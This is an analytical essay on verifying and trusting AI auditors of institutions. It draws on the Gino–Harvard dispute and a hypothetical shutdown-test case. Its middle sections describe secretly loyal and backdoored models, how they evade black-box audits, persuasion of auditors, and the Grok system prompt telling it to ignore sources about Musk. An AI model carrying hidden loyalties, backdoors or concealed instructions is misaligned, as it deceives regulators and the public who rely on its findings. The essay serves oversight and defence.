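Gino sued Harvard and the bloggers in August 2023. In September 2024 Judge Myong Joun dismissed her defamation claims against all of them (Poets & Quants, 2024) but let her contract claim against Harvard continue. On 2 November 2026 he ruled for Harvard without a trial on all eight claims then before him. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that he said Harvard's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis" but stressed that he had not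 decided whether Gino committed misconduct.

The case was still open at the end of that month. *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that Gino asked the judge to revive the contract claim. She argued that only one of the four studies fell within Harvard's six-year limit for allegations, and that Harvard's finding on that study relied on a timeline of computer files that Harvard's own expert disputed. Harvard's counterclaim for defamation was also pending.

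Five years after the bloggers sent in their report, no court had ruled on whether the accusation was true, but anyone who downloaded the spreadsheet could have confirmed in an afternoon that its rows were out of order.

### Where looking up the evidence is not enough

Suppose the auditor in the shutdown case quotes an engineer's message: "Leave those three out of the table." The regulator finds the message and confirms that the quotation is accurate, but the next sentence reads, "They go in the fault report we're sending to customers." The regulator would catch this omission by reading the whole conversation rather than only checking the citation. Sometimes the missing context is a phone call that left no record, and only the company can supply it.

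Fabricated records are a harder problem, and they can favour either side. In October 2023 Gino said she had found the spreadsheet Harvard should have used for the 2012 experiment, and that it fully matched the published results. Harvard says she fabricated it. Comparing the file with the paper can't show who is right, because a forger would make sure they matched.

The dispute therefore depended on dates. Harvard copied Gino's work laptop in 2021 and again in 2024. Only the later copy contained the new file, which had the same name and folder as an older file with different contents. The file was last saved in September 2023 according to Excel's own record, but in July 2010 according to the laptop's catalogue. Copying a file can make the catalogue date newer than Excel's date but not older, so Harvard's expert concluded that somebody had backdated it. Gino has sworn that the file is genuine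 and that she found it among materials from her former office. Simonsohn is not a neutral narrator, since Gino had sued him, and the court has not settled the matter. An AI auditor with only the 2024 copy could have noticed the conflicting dates, but not that an older file had disappeared.

Confidentiality can keep outsiders from seeing even sound evidence. When the bloggers went public, they could say only that the original survey files would prove them right or wrong. Harvard's 1,288-page investigation report became public because of the lawsuit, after The New Yorker had asked the court to unseal records, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*. Simmons needed only four of those pages to reconstruct the original ratings. An institution that can't release a whole file can often release the few columns the accusation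 depends on, with names removed. If it releases nothing, the public has to trust whoever has read the file, even if that is a regulator.

Some findings describe a pattern across many documents. An auditor might read 40,000 messages and report that staff avoided putting test failures in writing, citing 400 examples. Instead of reading all 40,000 messages, the regulator can read 60 of the 400 examples, drawn at random. If all 60 fit the description, it can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of the 400 do. It should also sample the other 39,600 messages, because staff may have discussed failures openly in many of them.

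Even an accurate count may mean little, because an auditor that checks an honest company for 1,000 suspicious patterns, each with a 1 percent chance of appearing, will find about ten. The auditor therefore has to report how many patterns it tried and how common the reported one is at comparable companies. The Data Colada bloggers faced a small version of this objection, that they had picked out the odd parts of calcChain. They answered it by showing long stretches of the list that were in order.

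### What a checkable report contains

A checkable report gives an exact location for every factual statement, including the version of the file, and enough of the surrounding text to expose a misleading quotation. It shows its calculations, so that a reader can redo them. It also includes the evidence against its own conclusion and the searches that found nothing. Suppose the auditor in the shutdown case had also searched the company's maintenance tickets and email. Its finding might then read:

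> Page 12 of the safety report lists 40 runs of the emergency-shutdown test and no failures. The test log exported on 3 March lists 43 runs. Three of them (7.0 percent), runs 17, 29 and 41, are marked "fail", and all three took place on bench B. A maintenance ticket opened after run 41 mentions a loose cable on that bench. A search of the report author's email for the test name and the three run numbers found nothing. The company received these entries on 4 March and replied that its report is accurate, but did not explain the difference. The finding is therefore recorded as an unexplained discrepancy. The records do not show whether the author knew of the failures.

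This is more useful to the regulator than an accusation of deliberate concealment, because the regulator can check every sentence and knows what to ask next.

The report should include the institution's explanation because outsiders can test it too. If a loose cable caused the failures, they should have stopped once somebody fixed it, and the product should not have failed in the same way on another bench. Simmons similarly tested Gino's suggestion that somebody might have broken into her survey account and altered the original ratings, which would make the public file the true one. Participants had also described their feelings in words. One wrote that the event felt "dirty", and had the highest ratings for moral impurity in the survey account but the lowest in the public file. Across the 104 participants whose impurity ratings differed between the two versions, the words matched the ratings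 in the survey account and conflicted with those in the public file. If Gino's explanation were right, the intruder's false ratings would have matched the participants' words better than their real ratings did.

Data Colada normally asks the people it writes about for comment, but Uri and colleagues did not ask Gino before their first post. They argued that Harvard had presumably vetted the claims already and that the story was spreading on social media. An AI auditor may have a better reason to wait, since a warning gives a dishonest institution time to alter its records. The auditor can avoid this by securing a copy of the records before asking for comment. Harvard's expert could compare the two versions of the disputed file because Harvard had a copy of the laptop from 2021.

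Showing the evidence can also protect the accuser. ACLU's *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* describes the American rule that protects statements of opinion when speakers share the facts behind them. The Australian academics shared no such facts, and parliamentary privilege protected them instead.

An auditor can make a clean report partly checkable in the same way, by listing the files it read, the searches it ran and the figures it compared. A regulator could then repeat a few of the comparisons and see whether the list leaves out an obvious place to look, such as the log for bench B.

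## How an audited institution can influence its AI auditor

An institution with something to hide may try to keep its AI auditor's accusations from reaching outsiders, or to soften them first. Capture is influence by an interested party that makes an auditor's reports serve that party. An institution can capture an AI auditor by shaping the model's training, its system prompt, the documents it reads, and the replies to its objections, or by controlling who sees its report.

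The company in the shutdown case can try all of these because the auditor is its own system. If the regulator runs the model instead, the company still chooses the documents and writes the replies. A captured auditor's report could contain only true statements and still omit the three failed runs.

### A model's preference for its developer

A developer may unintentionally bias its model in its own favour. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight widely used models, mostly using a word-association task. The model received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "war", and had to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched their own names with pleasant words and a competitor's with unpleasant ones 87 to 98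 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for a model with no preference.

When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same task through its programming interface, the preference vanished, with scores of 51 and 53 percent. This is probably because the website's system prompt identifies the model as ChatGPT, while the interface leaves this out. Adding one line with that information brought the scores back above 90 percent. When the line instead identified GPT-4o as Gemini or Claude, the model almost always favoured that competitor.

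The researchers then used the names of the developers and their chief executives.

| Preference tested | Model told its true name | Model told it was the competitor's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Anthropic | 91% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over Anthropic | 74% | 13% |
| GPT-4o: Sam Altman (OpenAI) over Sundar Pichai (Google) | 38% | 9% |
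| GPT-4o: Altman over Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 80% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Altman | 96% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Amodei | 97% | 96% |

A model's preference for a company largely followed the name the model was given. The name had less effect on preferences between chief executives. GPT-4o favoured Google's Pichai over OpenAI's Altman even under its true name, perhaps because of how people write about the two men.

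These associations do not show that AI auditors go easy on their developers. Lehr and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs but did not systematically favour men when choosing candidates for those jobs. They therefore asked models to rate a medical chatbot, a security product built on one of the models, and a job candidate who had praised one model and dismissed another. The models rated the option linked to their assigned name significantly higher in 20 of 24 comparisons. The gaps were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers estimate that a model choosing between the two options would pick the one linked to its assigned name 65.6 percent of the time. Instructing the models to be neutral and unbiased barely changed this.

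That is closer to an audit, but no experiment gave a model a set of records and asked whether its developer had lied. A slight preference probably matters little when the auditor is checking whether a log contains 40 runs or 43, but it could matter more when the auditor has to decide whether an omission was deliberate or whether mild wording misleads.

An outsider can test for this kind of bias by giving the auditor the same records twice, once under its developer's name and once under a competitor's. A consistent difference between the findings would be much better evidence of a biased audit than any list of words.

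### Hidden loyalties

A developer could also train a preference into the auditor on purpose. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. A secretly loyal AI auditor might be strict with every company except the one it is loyal to.

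Researchers have built models with such tendencies to learn how often investigators can find them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden tendencies and not to admit to it. One tendency was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally, which is close to what a captured auditor would do.

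The investigator was an AI system built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted a success if any of the ten was right, but a real investigator would still have to work out which guess was right.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a narrower loyalty into three sizes of Qwen, another openly available model. The models encouraged violence or sabotage in about 70 percent of conversations where the user held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician, and in very few other conversations. The researchers tried five techniques for exposing the loyalty, from asking direct questions to making the model write the user's side of a conversation, and collected 30 answers with each.

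| Study | What the investigator had | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of investigations |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat plus the best extra tool | 58.0% of investigations |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The hardest quarter of the models, averaged over all tools | 22.2% of investigations |
| Lamerton and Roger | Five techniques, politician unknown | 0% of answers |
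| Lamerton and Roger | Five techniques, politician known | 0% to 17% of answers, depending on model and technique |

The best tool in the study by Sheshadri and colleagues gave the model many plain-text openings to continue, outside the usual conversation format. Tools that read the model's internal computations did worse, and they did not help at all with the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers. With that model, the investigator did best when it made the model write the user's messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then checked how the model treated such users.

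The 17 percent in the last row is more encouraging than it looks, because it means five out of 30 answers were revealing, which would make most investigators look harder. A regulator that suspects capture also has an advantage because it already knows whom the auditor would be protecting. But many combinations of model and technique produced no revealing answers even when the investigators knew who the politician was. When Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted training examples with much more ordinary material, no technique worked more than once in 30 answers.

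Inspecting the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random samples from each training set and rated how worrying each one was. In the set where 12.5 percent of the material was planted, five of the seven samples with the top rating came from the planted part. In the set where about 3 percent was planted, one of the three did. These numbers are very small, and a careful attacker could write examples that look harmless, but even one flagged example gives an investigator somewhere to start.

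*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that external auditors of unreleased models can generally only send them text and read the output. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want developers to keep auditable records of what data they used and where it came from, and tamper-proof logs of their systems. An outsider could find traces of a loyalty planted in a model in those records and logs.

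An AI auditor can be captured through a backdoor, a trained response to a particular trigger. For example, it could write milder findings whenever it sees one company's name. This doesn't require the auditor to scheme for somebody across many situations, which Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to do. Backdoors are already feasible. Lamerton and Roger used fewer than 900 examples to train a simple one, in which the model answers a fixed sentence with a fixed phrase. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that 32 examples were enough to put a backdoor into a model that screens text for rule violations. Researchers planted these backdoors for study, so the results show what institutions could do, not how often they do it.

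### The system prompt

Rewriting a system prompt takes minutes and requires no model training. In February 2025, such a change became public at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok 3 searched the web and the social network X to answer questions. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources that call Musk* reports that an X user going by Wyatt Walls published screenshots of Grok's instructions. The instructions included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to his post, reproduced by Latin Times, the line came from the part of the prompt on search results.

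According to eWeek, a user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print all the instructions it followed when finding sources for the answer.

*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results saying* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction and said an employee had added it without asking anyone. He said that Musk was not involved and that the company removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. He also argued that the system had worked, because xAI left its prompts open to users. That is partly fair, since users did find the line. But according to *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (The Decoder, 2025), the prompt also told Grok not to display it, which Babuschkin described as a precaution against including it in answers by accident. If his account is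 right, one employee could change what a widely used model would read about the company's owner.

The instruction removed a class of sources before Grok composed its answer, but didn't order it to write anything false. Readers of the answer had no way to tell that sources were missing. The instruction did not work perfectly, since Walls still got Grok to insult both men. A company could do the same to its AI auditor by telling it to disregard messages from former employees, or to dismiss any test failure without a signed report.

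The best evidence of such a line is the prompt itself, with a record of who changed it and when. Without those, an outsider can ask the model for its prompt, as Grok's user did. But a model generates a copy of its prompt as it generates any other text, so the copy may be incomplete or invented. In Grok's case, Babuschkin's confirmation settled the matter. Grok also had a very large number of curious users, while an auditor inside a machinery company has few, and they work for the company.

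An institution's influence on its AI auditor may not appear even in a complete copy of the prompt. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt with a paid account. He asked for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and Grok searched X for Musk's posts about it. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views but often* (2025) reports that Grok had no official instruction to do this. xAI said it was working on a fix to the underlying model, which suggests that the cause lay there. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views before* (2025) reports that xAI meanwhile changed the prompt to require answers based on independent analysis, not on the stated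 beliefs of Musk or xAI.

Grok 4's behavior came to light because its list of searches was visible. An outsider examining an AI auditor should therefore ask for its searches as well as its instructions. An auditor that looked up the chief executive's statement on the shutdown tests before it opened the test log would deserve some suspicion, whatever its instructions were.

### The choice of documents

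A company that supplies the records can hide the three failed runs without deleting them. It could send a summary table instead of the log, or include the log among thousands of files totaling 200,000 pages. It could also attach a note that defines a valid run as one on a certified bench, and treat bench B, where all three failures happened, as uncertified. The auditor might then accurately report that every valid run passed.

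Rohit Krishnan argues in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2026 post on his blog Strange Loop Canon, that an AI auditor has no career or friendships for a company to exploit, but it depends on its context: what somebody has summarised for it, which facts stand out, and what counts as success.

Each method leaves different evidence. If the company deletes runs 17, 29 and 41, the numbering has gaps. If it renumbers the remaining runs from 1 to 40, the numbers no longer match other records, such as the maintenance ticket that mentions run 41. If the company sends too many files, the regulator can compare the files its auditor opened with the files it received, and may find that the auditor read very few of them. If the company defines a valid run in a way that excludes the failures, the regulator can check whether the definition dates from before or after they happened.

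Regulators can also choose documents themselves. Suppose a company holds 1,000 relevant messages and wants to hide 30. If the regulator demands 100 messages picked at random from the mail server's index, there is about a 96 percent chance that they include at least one of the 30. The company then has to hand over any hidden messages in the sample or explain why it won't. This works only if the index is complete, so it should come from a system the company runs for ordinary purposes, not from a list its lawyers drew up for the audit.

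### Replies to the auditor

An audited institution needs a chance to reply, because the auditor may have misunderstood the records. Krishnan tested whether replies can also persuade an AI auditor to drop a justified objection. He built 150 cases in which one AI model, the actor, had to justify a decision about procurement, an exception to access rules, or what to disclose in a model card (a document like a system card). In every case the actor had some valid evidence, but not enough to meet a condition in the written policy.

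Each case ran in stages:

1. The actor submitted its decision and evidence.
2. A second model, the auditor, gave a first verdict.
3. In most groups, the actor replied.
4. The auditor gave a final verdict.
5. A scorer checked whether the reply had contained any new admissible evidence, and whether the evidence supported the final verdict.

Krishnan counted a case as persuasion-induced false compliance if the auditor began with a suspicious or negative verdict, received no new evidence, and still ended with "compliant" or "compliant with caveats".

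The auditors wrongly cleared none of 25 cases when the audited actor did not reply. When it did, it persuaded them to clear it wrongly 12 percent of the time. Krishnan then reminded auditors to accept legitimate clarification but not to accept confidence, urgency or polish in place of evidence, and the rate fell to 4 percent. The remaining failures were all in the model-card cases, especially where the auditor had the raw evidence and the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning, which let the actor aim its reply at exactly the point the auditor had left unresolved.

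In one model-card case, a model had met its overall target but performed poorly for small businesses. The policy treated such weaknesses as important unless they were disclosed or covered by an approved measure. When the auditor objected, the actor conceded that its evidence was incomplete but proposed to certify the model with an explicit disclosure and leave the weakness to later tests. In one case in eight, the final verdict changed to compliant.

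The experiment is informal, and its evidence is limited. The post does not name the models or give the size of most groups. If the true error rate without a reply had also been 12 percent, all 25 cases would still have come out right about 4 percent of the time, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. The scoring is also debatable, because the policy accepted disclosed weaknesses and some people would consider certification with an explicit disclosure a sensible compromise. Because the actor was in the wrong in all 150 cases, the experiment couldn't measure how often a reply corrects an auditor's mistake. A rule against replies might prevent some false clean reports but add false accusations.

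If the 12 percent carried over to the example of 1,000 institutions, the auditor's detection rate would fall from 90 to about 79 percent, and it would catch 16 of the 20 dishonest institutions instead of 18. An institution could reduce detection much more by removing the relevant documents. An integrity reminder is easy to add to the system prompt, but when the audited company writes that prompt, it decides whether to include one.

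The trace consists of the first verdict, the reply and the final verdict, provided that somebody keeps all three. Krishnan suggests a rule that an auditor who first objected that a condition lacked support may give a clean final verdict only if the actor has supplied evidence for the condition, or the auditor has withdrawn the objection and explained why. He concedes that this is strict, because a new argument about old facts can be a good reason to change one's mind. In the shutdown case, a repair ticket for the loose cable would be new evidence, but a promise to test bench B again next quarter would not.

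### Suppressing the report

If its other methods fail, the company can keep the auditor's accusation from outsiders. It can stop the run before the report is complete, file the report as confidential legal advice, or send it to a manager who never opens it. It can also rerun the audit until it gets a favourable report and publish only that one. To an outsider, a suppressed accusation looks the same as an audit that found nothing or never took place.

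If a company deletes an audit report, traces may survive in systems it did not think to clean. The record system may log that the auditor opened the test files on a certain night. If an outside supplier hosts the model, its invoices show how much the company used it and when. If the company paid for 12 monthly audits but can produce only 11 reports, outsiders can ask what happened to the missing one. Employees who read the deleted report may also tell outsiders about it.

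These traces are useful only to someone who already suspects that a report exists. A company can fix this by announcing the audit and its publication date in advance, so that a missing report becomes evidence of dishonesty. Suppose dishonest companies would miss the date 70 percent of the time, and honest ones 10 percent of the time for ordinary reasons such as illness or software trouble. If 2 percent of companies are dishonest, a missed date would multiply the odds of dishonesty by seven, raising the probability from 2 percent to 12.5 percent.

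### What a captured auditor's accusation is worth

If a company has biased an auditor in its own favour and the auditor still accuses it, outsiders may have more reason than usual to believe the accusation.

The likelihood ratio of an accusation is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. For the neutral auditor in the example of 1,000 institutions, it is 18. A captured auditor that accuses only 20 percent of the dishonest institutions and 0.5 percent of the honest ones would have a ratio of 40. Among the same 1,000 institutions, it would make about nine accusations, four of them correct. Its precision would be 45 percent, compared with 27 percent for the neutral auditor.

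An auditor's silence also has a likelihood ratio, equal to (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false alarm rate). When the neutral auditor stays silent, the ratio is about 0.11, and the probability of dishonesty falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. The captured auditor's silence has a ratio of about 0.80, which lowers the probability only to 1.6 percent. The company gives up very little by allowing the captured auditor to examine its records, and it can then announce that an AI system did so and raised no concerns.

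The ratio of 40 depends on how the capture works. In the example, capture removes 90 percent of the false accusations but only 78 percent of the true ones. That is plausible if the company has told its auditor to make an accusation only when the evidence is overwhelming, since false accusations usually rest on weaker evidence.

| Auditor | Accuses dishonest institutions | Accuses honest institutions | Likelihood ratio of an accusation | Precision at a 2% base rate | Chance of dishonesty after silence |
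|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 5% | 18 | 27% | 0.2% |
| Captured: reports only overwhelming evidence | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 45% | 1.6% |
| Captured: company blocks reports at random | 20% | 1.1% | 18 | 27% | 1.6% |
| Captured: company blocks only true accusations | 20% | 5% | 4 | 8% | 1.7% |

The bottom row describes a shrewd company that lets false accusations through because it can refute them. Each refutation makes its auditor look both independent and unreliable. An outsider who knew only that the company controlled the auditor, and so gave its accusations extra weight, would be badly wrong. But in all three rows where the company has captured the auditor, the auditor's silence is almost no evidence of honesty. There is therefore much stronger reason to distrust a captured auditor's clean reports than to trust its accusations.

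### Rivals who want an accusation

The argument for a ratio of 40 also assumes that only the audited company has influenced the auditor. A competitor, a dismissed employee or a hostile government would want more accusations.

An institution's employees and rivals can influence its AI auditor in several ways. An employee can plant a document. A competitor can send the regulator a one-sided file for the regulator's model to read. Outsiders can also influence a model's training, because developers collect much of their training data from public sources. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which gave users a way around its safeguards. They also cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of several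 sizes. The auditor's developer may itself be a rival of the institution. The associations that Lehr and colleagues measured favoured the model's own company and disfavoured its competitors, so an AI developer has some reason to object if a competitor's model audits it.

Suppose an auditor under a rival's influence accuses 95 percent of dishonest institutions and 30 percent of honest ones. Its accusations have a likelihood ratio of about 3, so at a base rate of 2 percent, only 6 percent of them are correct. But its silence is strong evidence of honesty, because it accuses so readily. Silence lowers the probability of dishonesty to about 0.15 percent, further than the neutral auditor's silence does.

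The outsider may not know who has influenced the auditor. Suppose a regulator believes that the company controls the auditor and that the auditor reports only overwhelming evidence, but allows a 10 percent chance that a rival controls it instead. On average, the auditor then accuses 27.5 percent of dishonest institutions and 3.45 percent of honest ones. The ratio between these rates is 8, down from 40 if the company were certain to be in control, and lower than the neutral auditor's. Even a 1 percent chance of a rival's control reduces it to 26. A company-controlled auditor makes so few false accusations that a small chance of a rival's control can account for most of them. The regulator therefore has to be nearly certain that no rival is involved before it gives the accusation extra weight.

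An accused company has good reason to claim that someone sabotaged the auditor, whether or not it is true. The regulator can test the claim by asking the company which document somebody planted, or which line of the prompt somebody changed, and looking for evidence of the change. It can also give the same auditor records from companies it knows to be honest. If the auditor accuses many of them, the claim gains support. If it accuses none, any sabotage by a rival would have to target this company specifically, perhaps through a backdoor triggered by its name. Repeating the test with the company names swapped would help reveal such a backdoor.

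### Minor admissions that hide major faults

A company can also exploit the extra trust that people give to reports against the author's interest. Suppose its auditor publishes a finding that the safety report gives the wrong date for two of the 40 runs. The company thanks it and corrects the dates. The public sees a company whose own AI criticises it, while the three failed runs remain undisclosed.

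A small published criticism is evidence that an auditor is neutral only if neutral auditors publish such criticisms more often than captured ones do. If 60 percent of neutral auditors publish at least one and only 10 percent of captured auditors do, seeing one multiplies the odds that the auditor is neutral by six. Once companies learn this, they can let captured auditors publish small criticisms just as often, which reduces the multiplier to one and makes the criticism useless as evidence of neutrality.

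In Anthropic's July review, Mythos 5 reported two shortfalls. Either a reviewer free to write anything or one that avoided serious charges could have reported them. The shortfalls were more than cosmetic, which counts somewhat in the review's favour, but readers can't tell from them whether a graver finding would also have reached the public.

Outsiders have to work out the likelihood ratio separately for each alleged fault. A captured auditor's report of two wrong dates may be strong evidence that the dates are wrong, because the company gained nothing from a false report. The same report doesn't mention the shutdown failures, but at a base rate of 2 percent, the probability of dishonesty given that omission is still at least 1.6 percent.

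## Proving which model, instructions and records produced a finding

The company in the shutdown case can dispute any finding by claiming it came from a different model, an altered prompt or a false log. The regulator can test this claim only if someone took precautions before the audit began, because afterwards the company may be the only party with the files.

### Digests, signatures and secure hardware

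A digest is a short number that a public formula computes from a file. The widely used formula SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the file contains one line or a million pages. Changing one character produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. A regulator who holds only the digest of a test log can't read the log, but can later recognise it and reject any altered copy. (Short records need extra care. An outsider could guess the entry "run 29: fail" and compute its digest to confirm the guess, so the company should add random characters to such entries first.)

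A digital signature shows who signed a file. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. A signed log can still be false, but the signer can't easily deny having signed it.

A witnessed log stops its keeper from quietly rewriting old entries. The keeper computes a digest of every entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until only one remains. The keeper sends this last digest, the root, to an outside witness. A log of 43 entries takes six rounds of pairing, so to prove later that an entry was in the log, the keeper shows the entry and up to six other digests, from which the witness can recompute the root. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's, in the same order, with new entries only at the end. Public logs of website certificates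 already work this way.

Secure hardware extends these checks from files to computations. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that runs a program in encrypted memory, which even the machine's owner can't normally read or change. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains that the manufacturer burns a private key into the chip and the chip computes a digest of the software it is running. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains this digest.

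### The shutdown audit, step by step

Suppose the company agrees to be audited by an AI running in an enclave. The procedure below combines checks from Ghanem and Al-Bander with a design that *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes for AI auditors that read an institution's private files.

1. From the first test onwards, the test-bench computer adds an entry to a witnessed log after every run, and the regulator receives the new root each evening.
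2. Before the audit, the company and the regulator agree on the model, the system prompt, the auditing software and the list of files. They compute a digest of each and enter the digests in the log.
3. The enclave starts. Its chip attests to the software and to a new public key, whose private half exists only inside the enclave. The software computes digests of the model and the prompt as it loads them, and the regulator compares all of these with the digests from step 2.
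4. Whenever the auditor opens a file, its software computes the file's digest and stops the audit if that digest is not on the agreed list.
5. The auditor and the company's file server each keep a running digest of their exchange and sign it at every step.
6. The auditor signs its finding together with the final running digest, and both go into the witnessed log.

The running digest works as follows. Write D for the digest formula, qᵢ for the auditor's i-th request and aᵢ for the answer. Then

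Hᵢ = D(Hᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, aᵢ)

The first value, H₀, comes from the digest of the file list and a ticket that identifies the session. Each value depends on everything before it, so nobody can change the fourth answer without changing every later digest, including the one in the finding.

Anyone who later receives the records can check the attestation against the agreed digests, then the signing key against the attestation, then each record's signature, and finally each record's place under a root that the regulator holds.

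Now suppose that run 29 failed and the company wants to remove it.

| When the company removes run 29 | What the checks show |
|---|---|
| From the test log, after the regulator has received that evening's root | The remaining entries no longer produce the root |
| From the file, after step 2 but before the auditor opens it | The file's digest is not on the list, and the audit stops |
| From the transcript, after the audit | The running digest no longer matches the one in the finding |
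| Before the bench computer records the run | Every check passes, on a log of 42 runs |

A mismatch proves that the log has changed, but not who changed it or what the missing entry contained. If the regulator has kept the individual digests as well as the roots, it can at least see that the 29th entry is missing and demand a copy.

Companies are most likely to skip step 1, because it has to start long before anyone plans an audit. Without it, the digests protect only what the log contained when the audit began. If the company and the regulator fixed the digests on 3 March, the company could have deleted run 29 on 2 March and still passed every check. The regulator would then have to rely on evidence outside the log, such as maintenance tickets and invoices from the test bench's owner.

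### How much tampering each kind of evidence reveals

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the tampering it would reveal. Each higher grade reveals everything the grade below does, and more. In the table, "provider" means the business that supplies the model.

| Grade | Evidence | Additional tampering it reveals | Example from the shutdown case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account | None | The auditor states that it read the whole log |
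| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The AI system changes its own record | The provider's log shows that the auditor opened only half the file |
| 2 | Signed records in a witnessed log | The operator, host or provider changes a record after its digest has reached the witness | The company deletes run 29 a week after the test |
| 3 | Records from attested execution | The provider invents a record before sending its digest | Somebody composes a transcript of an audit that never ran |

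None of the grades reveals an attack on the secure hardware itself.

The evidence as a whole gets the lowest grade of any record the conclusion depends on, and that grade then enters the paper's combined grading of an audit. An AI auditor in an enclave may produce a grade 3 transcript, but if it read an ordinary log file that the company's staff could edit, the evidence for the three failures is only grade 1. To raise it to grade 3, the company would also have to run the test-recording software in an enclave. Even then, a technician could run a test with the recorder unplugged, and the log would not include it.

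Grade 2 needs no special hardware and is enough for many disputes. Ghanem and Al-Bander work through four possible faults in an imaginary audit of a purchasing system. In one, an operator later rewrites the list of exceptions, which a witnessed log always exposes and provider logs never can. None of the four faults requires grade 3. It becomes necessary when the outsider suspects that somebody made up the records from the start, as an accused company may well allege.

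### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

An outsider who uses a commercial model service usually gets text back with no attestation of which model produced it. The service may answer some requests with a cheaper model than the one it names. A company that hosts its own auditor could likewise substitute a weaker model so that the auditor misses more dishonesty.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tried tests that ordinary customers could run to check which model they were getting, and most of them failed. Models asked about themselves gave at most their family and developer, and a system prompt telling them they were Llama often changed even that. Classifiers trained by earlier researchers could tell different models apart by style about 98 percent of the time, but when the alternative was a compressed copy of the same model, they were right about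 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Comparing answers word for word also failed because, even with random choice turned off, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy of the model over 100 prompts, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

The strongest evidence came from the probabilities a model assigns to each fragment of text, but many services withhold these. A dishonest service can also recognise likely test questions and send only those to the real model.

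A newer test needs only the returned text. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies describes how an auditor with its own copy of the claimed model can calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

1. For every fragment of an answer, the test takes the fragment's surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability) and subtracts the average surprise that the model would expect at that point.
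2. It adds up these differences and divides the sum by its standard deviation, which gives the answer a score z.
3. It adjusts the assumed temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, until the scores of the whole batch centre on zero. This removes most of the effect of honest differences in settings.
4. It counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the count with a threshold from simulated honest services.

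The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on 26 apparently honest services. When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, calibrated in the same way, detected no substitutions in the main comparison. But the new test detected nothing in one setting, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model at the same size.

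The test caught that earlier release more easily when it came from another provider, with a detection rate of 69 percent and a false alarm rate of at most 0.2 percent. At those rates, a flag would multiply the odds of substitution by more than 300, while a pass would reduce them only to about a third of their previous value. A pass is even weaker evidence if the substitute may be one that the test cannot detect.

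Running the test with 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in service charges, so regulators could run it many times. But outsiders can't use it on a model whose weights the developer keeps secret. It examines a batch of new answers, so it can't show which model wrote a finding last month. It is also designed to tolerate added system prompts, because honest providers use them, which makes it a poor way to discover that somebody told the auditor to ignore bench B.

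### Attested audits of confidential records

Attestation can identify the model and prompt behind a particular finding while keeping the records private. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents such a procedure for testing AI models. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the test and publishes a signed statement linking the result to digests of the model, the test software and the test questions. The shutdown audit could use the same arrangement, with the company's records in place of the questions.

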